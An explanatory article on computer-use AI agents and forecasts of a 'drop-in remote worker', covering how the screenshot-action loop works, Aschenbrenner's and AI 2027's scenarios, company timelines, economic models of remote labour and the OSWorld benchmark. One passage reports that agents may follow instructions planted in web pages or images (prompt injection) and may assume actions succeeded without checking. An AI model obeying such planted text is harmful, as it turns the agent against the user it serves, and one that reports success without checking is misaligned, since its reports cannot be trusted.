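# General computer use and the drop-in remote worker: forecasts, evidence and objections

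## What a drop-in remote worker is, and why computer use is thought to bring one

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that can fill a remote job without the employer redesigning the job, the software or the team. An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, unlike a chatbot, which only answers messages. The employer gives it roughly what a new hire working from home would get: a login, a computer, access to the shared files and somebody to report to. The term is used mostly in forecasting, and people who use it disagree about when AI systems will be this capable and how much would change if they were.

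The phrase "drop-in remote worker" became widely known in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length essay on the future of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had previously worked at OpenAI. The essay used it for an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a human hire, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the firm's software and, given a big project, completes the equivalent of weeks of human work on its own. This was one part of a larger forecast that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level across knowledge work, was plausible by 2027. That August, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that "demand further scrutiny".

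In the essay that made the phrase known, Aschenbrenner thought the chatbots of 2024 needed three things to become drop-in remote workers: onboarding, the ability to keep at a problem, and computer use. On onboarding, he compared GPT-4, OpenAI's model of the time, to a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. The same hire is quite useful a month later, and he thought that giving a model very large amounts of company text to read might have the same effect as that month. On keeping at a problem, he estimated that GPT-4 could make coherent use of only hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). That is a few minutes' thought, assuming a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, and a project of several months would take millions. He called computer use "perhaps the most straightforward of the three". A forecast that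 dates the remote worker from the arrival of computer use therefore assumes that the other two will already be in place or will arrive at about the same time.

Researchers have since adopted the image of the AI coworker. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) uses it in its title and lists continual system maintenance among the directions for future work.

### The screenshot-action loop

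A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, developer documentation for the company's Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to put a picture of a cat on the desktop. The model first requests a screenshot, and a program running alongside it takes one and sends back the image. The model uses the image to choose its next action, which it returns as a short piece of structured text, such as a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program, not the model, then performs the click on a real or virtual computer and sends back a new screenshot. This program is part of what developers call the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another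 action or reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds. Microsoft summarizes the cycle as "screenshot → action → screenshot", and OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide, describes the same cycle in five steps.

The set of actions is small. Anthropic's current version has 17, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, holding down a key, waiting, and zooming in on a region of the screen to read small text. The first public version, from October 2024, could not drag or zoom, and it took one action per turn. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compared the model's view of the screen to a flipbook, a series of stills instead of video, so the model could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. The agent can now return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a fresh screenshot. The scaffold runs them in order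 and stops at the first failure, so the model can plan again from what happened.

Developers have also begun to give agents ways to read and operate an interface beyond screenshots and single clicks. Anthropic offers a separate tool for web pages that lets the agent read the page's structure and select a particular field or button, instead of aiming at a position on the screen. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the interface by writing short programs, which can combine many clicks and keystrokes with loops and conditions in a single step. Such agents no longer work quite as a person does, but they still use the same windows and forms, which is what matters for the forecasts.

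In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic still warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action has succeeded without checking, can have trouble with dropdown menus and scrollbars, and may follow instructions it finds on a web page or in an image even when they conflict with the user's. Attackers can exploit this last weakness by planting such instructions, a technique known as prompt injection.

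### Why a general interface matters

Software companies designed most office programs for people to look at and click on. One program normally uses another through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands provided by the second program's maker. Many programs have no API, or one that covers only some of their functions, and someone has to build and maintain each connection separately. An agent that depends on APIs can therefore do only the work for which someone has already built the connections.

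Computer use removes that condition, at least in principle. Anthropic said that developers, who until 2024 had made tools fit the model, could now make the model fit the tools. Its stated aim was a model that could use "essentially any piece of software". It said it was surprised by how fast Claude had generalized after training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, but it gave no figures. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) made the same case for a "universal interface" of screen, mouse and keyboard, which would open up the "long tail" of digital work, meaning the many small uses that models tied to special connections cannot reach.

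Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API, and the Files API*, a product announcement from August 2026, quotes a customer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems that have no API. The customer reported that, with the updated tool, its longest claims procedure went from 32 minutes to 13, the cost per task fell by about 30%, and completion reached 100%. This is thin evidence of how well such agents perform in general, because the vendor chose the testimonial and it gives no count of cases or definition of completion. It is better evidence that some workplaces have software an agent can use only through the screen.

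Aschenbrenner also drew an economic conclusion from this generality. He argued that AI models less capable than a drop-in remote worker take a lot of tedious work to fit into a business (he called this "schlep"), because the firm has to change its procedures and build infrastructure around them. A drop-in remote worker would need far less of this work, because firms already have procedures for taking on people. He thought it plausible that such an agent would arrive before firms had finished fitting in the weaker models, in which case the economic value they get from AI might rise almost in a jump.

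An agent still takes some work to set up. In the arrangement OpenAI describes for developers, the customer's application still manages the session, permissions and cleanup. OpenAI also advises running the agent on an isolated machine, limiting its network access and requiring human approval before it makes changes. A firm has to give a new employee permissions too, and how much the setup work differs between the two is a practical question.

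### Tasks, jobs and the number of remote jobs

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating tasks and jobs as the same thing. A task is one piece of work with a result, such as filing an insurance claim, while a job is a changing set of tasks for which one person is responsible. The person who handles claims also notices when a document looks wrong, decides which of forty cases cannot wait, follows up with a doctor's office by phone, and has to account for her work when a claim goes wrong. Some of these tasks are not in her job description, and the set will be somewhat different next year.

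A second distinction is between assistance and substitution. An agent assists when a person still does the work, only faster or better, and it substitutes when the firm no longer needs a person for that work. In an example imagined by Anthropic, an agent substitutes for a person on one whole task when it reads a claim's intake document, follows the team's filing procedure, completes the submission on the insurer's website and saves the confirmation. In another Anthropic example, from the file-storage company Box, an agent assists by drafting a credit memo for a bank, and an analyst then reviews it. Neither agent replaces a whole job. A firm whose agent files all the claims might employ fewer claims handlers, or it might keep them all and process more claims. A drop-in remote worker, by definition, does replace a whole job, and Aschenbrenner wrote of dropping such agents in "to automate all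 the jobs that could be done remotely".

How many jobs is that? The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman produced a widely used estimate in 2020, when governments wanted to know how much work could continue under pandemic restrictions. They put the figure at 37% of US jobs. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in a summary of their work, they began from two surveys in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. One covers the context in which people work and the other their general work activities. If the answers for an occupation showed that it required something impossible at home, such as working outdoors every day, Dingel and Neiman classed the occupation as one that people cannot do from home. They then combined these classifications with figures on how many people each occupation employs. (The economist Alan Blinder had earlier made a comparable count of the jobs that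 firms could move abroad.)

The method counts an occupation as remote when nothing in the survey answers rules it out, so 37% is an estimate of what is feasible. Actual remote work was well below that at the time. The Bureau contrasts the estimate with the 2018 American Time Use Survey, in which less than a quarter of full-time workers worked from home on an average day, and those who did typically spent well under half their working hours at home.

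Dingel and Neiman's 37% figure counts jobs that don't tie the worker to a place, whether or not software could do them. Some of these jobs still depend heavily on the worker, such as a therapist who sees patients by video or a sales manager who persuades people by phone. The surveys do not measure whether an AI system could do either job, or whether the patients and customers would accept one. The classification also goes by occupation, which hides differences between people with the same job title. One accountant may work entirely from files while another spends half the week at clients' premises. And because the figure counts whole jobs, it leaves out the computer work inside jobs that are not remote, such as a nurse's record-keeping. The 37% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share of jobs a drop-in remote worker could do, though a computer-use agent could also do many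 tasks within other jobs.

### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the case for computer use as the decisive milestone comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The inputs and outputs of a remote job all pass through a computer.
2. An AI agent can operate any computer.
3. The agent can also do the rest of the job.
4. Its work is good enough, reliable enough and cheap enough for an employer to choose it.
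5. Firms can hand over the work as it stands.

Therefore AI agents will automate much knowledge work soon after (2) comes true.

Premise (1) is close to a definition and draws the least dispute. The disagreement is mostly about the knowledge a worker brings to the job. An experienced employee learned some of what she knows years ago, from colleagues or from her own mistakes, and she may be unable to put it into words or may never have written it down. This tacit knowledge affects what she types, but an agent cannot find it in a file.

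Premise (2) is an empirical claim, and people disagree about the date and about the word "any". A handful of trials that OpenAI published in January 2025 show how hard "any" is to satisfy. Its agent created a shopping list in a to-do program in 10 attempts out of 10, but formatted text correctly in an unfamiliar web editor in only 4 out of 10. It found a concert hall on a booking site 8 times out of 10 when the instructions included hints about using the site, and 3 times out of 10 without them. By the standards of late 2026, these are old results from a weak model. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar software is still what to look for in newer results, because firms often use internal software that was not in any model's training data.

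People disagree most sharply about (3), which covers Aschenbrenner's other two ingredients, learning how the company works and sustaining long projects. He expected fairly small technical changes to make both possible. Skeptics doubt that reading a company's documents can replace months of doing the job and being corrected. They regard continual learning, which means getting lastingly better at a job by doing it and receiving feedback, as a separate and unsolved problem.

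Premise (4) concerns both the agent's price and the cost of checking its work. The bank has to pay the analyst who reviews the credit memo, and if checking a piece of work takes nearly as long as doing it, a cheap agent may save little. People disagree about how reliable an agent has to be before an employer can stop checking its work, and the answer presumably varies a good deal with how serious a mistake would be.

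On (5), Aschenbrenner thought the remote worker fits into the firm because the firm already has a place for it. Critics reply that giving an agent a login does not transfer responsibility, security and trust to it. Some also question the aim, arguing that companies designed their roles for people, so building an agent to fit one may be a roundabout way of getting the underlying work done.

The words "soon after" in the conclusion also assume that by the time agents can operate any computer, (3), (4) and (5) already hold or are about to. The usual argument is that the models already have most of the skills and lack only the means to apply them. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 had "the raw smarts to do a decent chunk of many people's jobs". Anthropic took a related view in October 2024, when it described computer use as mainly lowering the barrier to applying a model's existing cognitive skills,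 without fundamentally adding to them. If models already have the skills a job requires, the interface was the obstacle, and removing it lets them do a great deal of work at once. If they lack some of those skills, an agent that can operate any computer will still fail at the job, and knowing when it learned to use a computer will be little help in predicting when it can take the job over.

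## Remote workers in AGI scenarios and economic models

### Unhobbling and the jump in value

The belief that AI models already have most of the skills for office work rests on an extrapolation. Aschenbrenner tracked "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better training methods. It grew by roughly 4.5 to 6 factors of ten from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He loosely compared GPT-2's ability to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. He expected another 3 to 6 factors of ten by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, which is a hundred-thousandfold increase. If this increase improved models as much as the earlier one had, he argued, they would probably outperform people with doctorates.

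A model that improves only in this way is still just a very clever chatbot. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, it becomes a coworker through "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, models usually failed at hard math problems, as a person would if they had to give the first answer that came to mind, until developers had the models write out their intermediate steps. He estimated that this one change was equivalent to increasing effective compute more than tenfold on math and reasoning problems.

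His best evidence came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On METR's tasks for agents, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40% with further training, better tools and a better scaffold. All three versions used the same base model, so developers can get much more out of a model without making it bigger. The remaining limits may not be as easy to overcome, since each is a different technical problem.

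Aschenbrenner hoped a model could be onboarded by reading a company's documents. He pointed to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a textbook and a dictionary supplied in its input. But he acknowledged in a side note that people turn what they read into lasting skill through practice, and that developers had no equivalent way to move what a model picks up from its input into the model itself. The Kalamang result is therefore better evidence that a model could learn from a new hire's first week of reading than that it could build skill over the following months.

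He thought models could not sustain long projects because the internet holds hardly any records of a person's full train of thought over a month of work, which left the models little to learn from. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked, might teach it to plan and catch its own mistakes. He expected computer use to come from models that handle images and sound as well as text, and he imagined agents joining Zoom calls. But he thought agents would get the most out of a computer only once they could also work for long stretches.

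Aschenbrenner's predicted jump in economic value depends on developers finishing this unhobbling before firms rebuild their procedures around weaker agents. He called the jump a "sonic boom", but claimed only that the increase could be "somewhat discontinuous".

A single large jump would also require agents to become easy to onboard in many occupations at about the same time, which seems doubtful. A programmer's work leaves a detailed written history that an agent can read, but a sales manager's mostly does not, so there might instead be a series of smaller jumps spread over years.

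Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the forecast could fail if training data ran out, or if unhobbling stalled and left the world with expert chatbots instead of coworkers. He also expected regulation and social choices to slow adoption in medicine and law. But he thought that automating just the job of an AI researcher would have enormous consequences, because automated researchers could then solve whatever problems were left.

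### *AI 2027*

Ten months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) built a month-by-month story around that last idea. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it develops a series of AI models.

In the story, the first computer-using agents go on sale in mid-2025 as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. These "stumbling agents" bungle tasks and attract few users, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. Specialized agents for coding and research get less public attention but begin to change those professions.

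OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to stay ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has sped up the company's work on algorithms by 50%. Agent-1 is like a scatterbrained employee who does well under close management. In late 2026, OpenBrain releases a version that costs a tenth as much, and AI takes some jobs. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal.

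OpenBrain trains the next model, Agent-2, continuously and updates it every day. The company also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, which costs about $4 billion a year according to a footnote (20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour). By March 2027 thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped to find better methods for memory and for learning from hard problems. These methods lead to Agent-3, which codes better than any human. In July OpenBrain sells the "cheap remote worker", a smaller version called Agent-3-mini that costs a tenth as much to run and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. By October AI is doing 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in a year, partly because AI has also created new jobs.

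In this story, the remote worker comes from faster AI research rather than from computer use. Agents can use a computer with limited skill two years earlier, and little changes. Automated coding then speeds up AI research, which produces the memory and the capacity for long projects that the early agents lacked. OpenBrain gets its remote worker almost as a by-product, by shrinking a model it built for research. On this account, how much faster AI companies are doing their own research is a better early sign of the remote worker than how well agents use a browser.

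The story also fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's integration claim. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that in July 2027, when the cheap remote worker is on the market, there has never been a better time to be a consultant on integrating AI into a business. If drop-in workers were as easy to integrate as the name implies, those consultants would have much less to do.

The authors considered the period up to the end of 2026 better grounded than what follows, because for those years they could mostly extend existing trends. They thought the changes of 2027 might plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. In notes added to the web version of *AI 2027*, they explain that 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts and that their medians were later. (A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened.)

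### The same yardstick in company documents

AI companies describe their goals in similar terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 critique by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, quotes the description at length. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and have every interface available to a person working virtually, including mouse and keyboard. Given a task that takes hours, days or weeks, it would work autonomously "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This describes an extraordinarily talented remote worker, and the mouse and keyboard are a small part of the description.

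Anthropic gave different dates for powerful AI. In a March 2025 blog post, it said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Its accompanying submission to the US government said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei's essay said 2026 was possible but it could take much longer. Greenblatt treated the prediction as a roughly even chance of powerful AI by early 2027 and put his own estimate at about 6%.

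To make the claim testable, he specified that such an AI could run AI research almost without human help and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There might not be enough computing power for all those jobs at once, but he guessed there would be enough for more than a quarter of America's remote white-collar work. He would count the prediction as false if AI is obviously incapable of all this by the start of July 2027.

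His main reason for doubt was the trend in METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When he wrote, the trend implied horizons of 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. To meet Anthropic's date, AI would have needed to take over nearly all research engineering by about then. He also expected the trend to overstate what models could do inside a company, where most work is harder to check than METR's tasks, so he halved the horizons.

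Greenblatt then gave reasons to expect delay even if AI automated engineering on schedule. The last few skills tend to be the hardest to train, so an agent may do almost everything an engineer does for quite a while before it can do the whole job. Extending automation from engineering to everything else might take another one to four years. He conceded that the trend was short, since AI had been doing serious software work on its own for only about a year and a half, which was one reason he didn't go lower than 6%. He said he would raise his estimate for early 2027 to perhaps 15%, with even odds by the start of 2031, if by June 2026 AI was making research engineers about three times faster and usually completing tasks of several weeks.

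Anthropic also used a remote worker as a safety threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger precautions as its models become more capable. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the wording of October 2024, in which one trigger was a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The other was AI research speeding up enough for effective compute to grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. The first trigger was about a whole job, but the company was to assess it by performance on representative tasks. It is unclear how well success on sampled tasks predicts the ability to do the whole job, and this problem affects most of the evidence on remote workers.

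Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 on February 24. The new threshold for AI research concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.1 in April with a clearer definition. A company could cross this threshold without replacing any researchers, if AI made the existing staff productive enough. It could also automate its junior researchers and stay below the threshold, if something else, such as computing power for experiments, limited progress.

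### The case for 2045

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expect the remote worker much later. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to do everything a person can do remotely around 2045. Besiroglu thought it might come about five years sooner. They still expect explosive economic growth eventually, and they had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work (Patel is an investor).

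Besiroglu based his argument on how often AI had gained big new capabilities. Over about ten years it had gained a few, such as mastery of complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning and coding. This was roughly one every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought AI might still need three more for remote work: coherence over very long periods, the ability to act on its own, and a full grasp of images, sound and other inputs. But he estimated that compute could grow by only another three or four orders of magnitude before it took up a sizable share of world output. Taken literally, his figures imply that AI would gain only about one more big capability by then, rather than all three.

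Besiroglu's list closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both include long projects and skilled use of a computer, but Aschenbrenner saw these as small fixes to a nearly finished system, while Besiroglu saw each as comparable to the arrival of language models. When Patel put the unhobbling argument to him, Besiroglu replied that someone could have said the same of AlphaZero, the game-playing program, and claimed that it needed only some text and context to become generally intelligent. Patel answered that the situation had changed, because developers now had a broadly knowledgeable model to build on and had added reasoning with what seemed to be a small fraction of the total compute. Besiroglu responded that reasoning looks like a modest addition only in hindsight, because in 2015 nobody had the models, data or hardware that later made it one.

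Erdil's best example of a missing capability came from the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could probably give a decent answer if asked how to get out of Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. If unhobbling means letting a model use what it already knows, then unhobbling should fix this failure, and the example shows only that nobody had fixed it yet. Besiroglu said his view would shift substantially if an AI could download an unfamiliar new game and play it to the end, which Erdil thought was still very far off.

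The two also think jobs are more complicated than most forecasters assume. Erdil complained that computer-use agents could not yet book a flight properly. He expected them to manage it by the end of 2025 but thought it would matter little, because booking is a small part of what a travel agent does. Patel objected that the rest of computer work consists of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil answered that everything people do in the world likewise consists of moving parts of their bodies, and that the hard part is combining the movements.

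These forecasts cover different milestones, so their dates are only roughly comparable. The superhuman coder in the table is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

| Forecaster | Stated | Milestone | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI able to do essentially all remote jobs | On course for 2027, with large error bars |
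| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Lifland, co-author of *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Late 2025 | Powerful AI | 6% by early 2027; more likely than not within ten years |
| Besiroglu | 2025 | AI able to do everything remote | Around 2040 |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI able to do everything remote | Around 2045 |

In July 2025, *AI 2027* pushed back its median forecast for the superhuman coder by a year and a half but kept 2027 as a serious possibility.

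### How economic models treat remote labor

Economists who model AI usually describe automation as a rising share of tasks. In one influential example, Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), AI can take over more tasks as the effective compute behind the largest training run grows. Automation then raises output and speeds up research, which leads to more compute and better algorithms. Davidson's central estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" includes some integration work, since it allows firms up to a year of engineering and reorganizing.

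Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has a similar loop. It combines models of compute-driven AI development, automation and economic growth, and investors in it decide how much to spend. It also includes adjustment costs, which slow investment. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE has a separate step at which AI learns to use a computer. Neither is really a test of Aschenbrenner's jump, because how smoothly automation proceeds depends largely on what the modeler assumes about the link between compute and tasks.

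In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett asked the narrower question of how much bigger the economy would be if AI did all remote work. He estimated that it would double in the most conservative case and grow more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which he considered more likely. According to the summary in *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, he had GPT-4o sort tasks into remote and non-remote, and it classified about 34% as remote. He then assumed that the remote tasks were largely the ones AI could automate. This takes for granted most of what is disputed about drop-in workers, so his figures are best read as estimates of their economic effect if they existed.

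The gap between his two cases comes largely from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can stand in for another. Suppose an economy makes its output $Y$ from remote labor $R$ and in-person labor $N$, with remote labor carrying a weight of one third. A standard formula for this is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{3}R^{\rho} + \tfrac{2}{3}N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},$$

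where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Set both kinds of labor to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1, and then let AI multiply remote labor by ten while in-person labor stays the same.

With an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to $R^{1/3}N^{2/3}$, and output rises to $10^{1/3}$, or about 2.15 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1, and output rises to $1/(\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{2}{3})$, or about 1.43 times its old level. An unlimited supply of remote labor would only remove the $\tfrac{1}{30}$ term, so output can never exceed 1.5 times its old level. The table adds a case in which remote labor is a good substitute for in-person labor.

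| Elasticity | Remote labor × 10 | Remote labor × 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 4.64 | None |
| 2 | 2.96 | 16 | None |

When the elasticity is low, the first few million digital workers bring most of the gain and the rest add almost nothing, because the economy runs short of nurses, electricians and drivers. The number of digital workers makes a large difference to output when the elasticity is high. In this setup, no number of digital workers can double output unless the elasticity is above about 0.63.

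The example leaves out that people who lose remote jobs can take in-person ones. If the whole remote third of the workforce moved and was just as productive in the new jobs, in-person labor would rise by half. With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times the remote labor, output would reach about 2.1 instead of 1.43. This assumption is generous, since accountants, for example, might have to retrain as electricians, but the result shows that a low elasticity limits the gain less once people can move.

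Barnett judged the real-world elasticity "likely high", drawing on the shift to remote work during the pandemic, when output held up better than one might have expected given how many people stopped working in person. But much of that shift consisted of people doing the same jobs from home, such as accountants doing the same accounts. It shows that many tasks do not need an office, which helps in estimating how large the remote share is. It is weaker evidence about whether a tenfold supply of accounting could make up for a shortage of plumbers.

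History gives some reason to expect a lower figure. Computers have made arithmetic vastly cheaper since the 1940s, but the economy has not grown nearly as much, because arithmetic soon stopped being scarce. Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation contributed to US growth over 70 years and use the results to simulate what AI might do. The elasticity probably rises over time, as firms find ways to replace a visit with a video call or a repair with remote monitoring. A value that fits the first two years after drop-in workers arrive could be too low for the next twenty.

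Restrepo (2025) considers the limiting case of that process, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In the limiting case, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, output grows in line with computing power, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. A drop-in remote worker falls short of this case because it leaves physical work to people, and at least some physical work is surely a bottleneck.

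Over the next few years, most of the uncertainty is about how capable AI will become. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the economy from 2026 to 2030. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and the workers it displaces must look for jobs in other occupations. The paper calculates what three possible paths for AI, labelled modest, substantial and extreme, would mean for growth, wages and unemployment, without predicting how capable AI will be. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point.

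## Predicted dates for reliable computer use, and how they fared

In 2025, several people at or close to AI companies predicted when agents would use computers well enough to do office work. Some of those dates have passed, and one falls at the end of this month. Some forecasters named a score that agents would reach on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Others named a piece of real work that agents would do, or a change in how companies operate.

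### Forecasts of agents in the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In April Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, said in an interview that he expected virtual employees to start appearing on corporate networks within a year. These would be agents with their own memories, company roles, accounts and passwords, which is close to a drop-in remote worker. Neither man said how many agents there would have to be, or how well they would have to work, for his prediction to count as correct.

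*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 65% by mid-2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. OpenAI's Operator scored 38% at the time, and the forecast put a skilled non-expert at about 70%.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, expected a much longer wait. In October 2025 he objected to the industry's talk of a "year of agents" and said it would be the "decade of agents". He meant an agent that could be hired like an employee or an intern. He thought agents could not yet fill that role because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other inputs poorly, were bad at using computers and did not remember what people taught them. Since computer use was only one of these shortcomings, early success at it would not by itself prove his forecast wrong.

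### The tax test

The best-known test for computer use came out of Patel's May 2025 interview with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, titled *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Douglas admitted that agents were slightly worse at computer use than he had expected a year earlier, but he called this a temporary lapse. He saw no fundamental difference between using a computer and writing software. He said models could already take in a screen, locate things in an image and reason about difficult ideas. The remaining difficulty, in his view, was that automatic feedback is somewhat harder to arrange for computer use than for math and code, where a program can check the answer.

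Douglas also thought the AI companies had not tried very hard. Coding was more valuable and easier to improve, so they assigned people to it first. Researchers also preferred to work on skills they respected in themselves, and they respected competition math more than building a model in Excel.

When Patel asked for dates, Douglas said that by May 2026 an agent would "totally" be able to apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, and he agreed that it would have no trouble booking flights. Patel asked whether an agent could also do his taxes by then, including going through every receipt and identifying which Amazon purchases were business expenses. Douglas said it could if someone at one of the companies cared about it. He expected an agent to be able to click through the tax program TurboTax, but he said it might well miss something and did not think people could place a high degree of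 trust in it. Bricken added that the agent would need a memory system and access to all of the user's accounts.

Patel moved the date to the end of 2026. Douglas said "Absolutely" when asked if an agent could reliably fill in receipts for company expense reports by then. But Patel wanted an agent that would go through his inbox, find a hotel reservation and decide if the champagne was a business expense. Douglas still said somebody would have to train a model to interpret the tax code for that. He expected that models could point out what they were unsure about by then, although he thought it would be tricky to get them to do this all the time.

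They also disagreed about what "reliably" should mean. Douglas asked how many returns Patel would get wrong if he had to do the taxes of everyone in America, and Bricken recalled overpaying his own taxes as a student. Patel answered that he would get the typical return right and would not make the sort of mistakes a model makes.

Patel's later account of the forecast is stronger than what Douglas said. In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that the two researchers expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses and ask about the doubtful ones. It would then submit Form 1040, the main US income tax return, to the Internal Revenue Service. In the exchange about taxes, neither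 researcher had predicted that the agent would write to people or submit the return, and Patel leaves out Douglas's condition.

If no company bothers to train a model on taxes and no agent can do them by the end of December, the forecast in Patel's essay is wrong but Douglas's is not, because Douglas's depends on whether somebody cares enough to do the training. That condition makes the forecast very hard to get wrong, and Patel complained during the interview that it wasn't a real prediction.

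As Patel noticed, Douglas's condition suggests that even at the end of 2026 a model could not do work that nobody had specifically trained it to do. AI companies would then have to train models for one occupation at a time, and computer use would lead to a long series of specialized products instead of a general remote worker.

### Why Patel expected 2028

Patel bet against reliable computer use arriving by the end of 2026. He gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including collecting receipts from different websites, pressing people for invoices and sending the form to the IRS.

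One of his three reasons for doubt was that agents get feedback slowly on long tasks. If a reinforcement learning task involves two hours of computer use, the model has to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the job properly. Screenshots and video also take more computing power to process than text.

Another reason was the shortage of training data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text freely available on the internet, but no comparable collection of recordings of people using software exists. Patel quoted Besiroglu and Erdil's company, Mechanize, which had asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Patel conceded that text might already have taught models a lot about how interfaces work, and that models good at coding might build millions of toy programs to practice on.

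Patel also thought that ideas that look simple in hindsight take years to get working. Training a model on math and coding problems with checkable answers sounds straightforward, but it took OpenAI about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first reasoning model. He expected computer use to be much messier.

The date itself came partly from an analogy. Patel thought computer use in 2025 was where language models had been with GPT-2, and that doing a business's taxes would require the equivalent of GPT-4. OpenAI had needed four years to get from one to the other. He expected some very impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, which he compared to GPT-3, a model that was remarkable but not very practical. (He considered the lack of continual learning a bigger obstacle, and gave it even odds of being overcome by 2032.)

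Kokotajlo replied that they hardly disagreed about taxes. He thought the tax milestone roughly matched the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*, which he now expected in early 2028, though he admitted the comparison might be too rough. The comparison is surprising because the tax milestone is only a week of paperwork. If he is right, office errands that most people find merely tedious are among the harder things to automate.

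### From 12% to above the human score

On short tasks, Douglas's forecast looks better than Patel's. OSWorld, released in 2024, has 369 tasks that involve ordinary programs on a real desktop system, such as a spreadsheet, an image editor or the system settings. A script checks the state of the computer at the end of each task. At first the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. The people were computer science students who did not already know the programs, so their score is closer to what a capable beginner would get than an experienced office worker.

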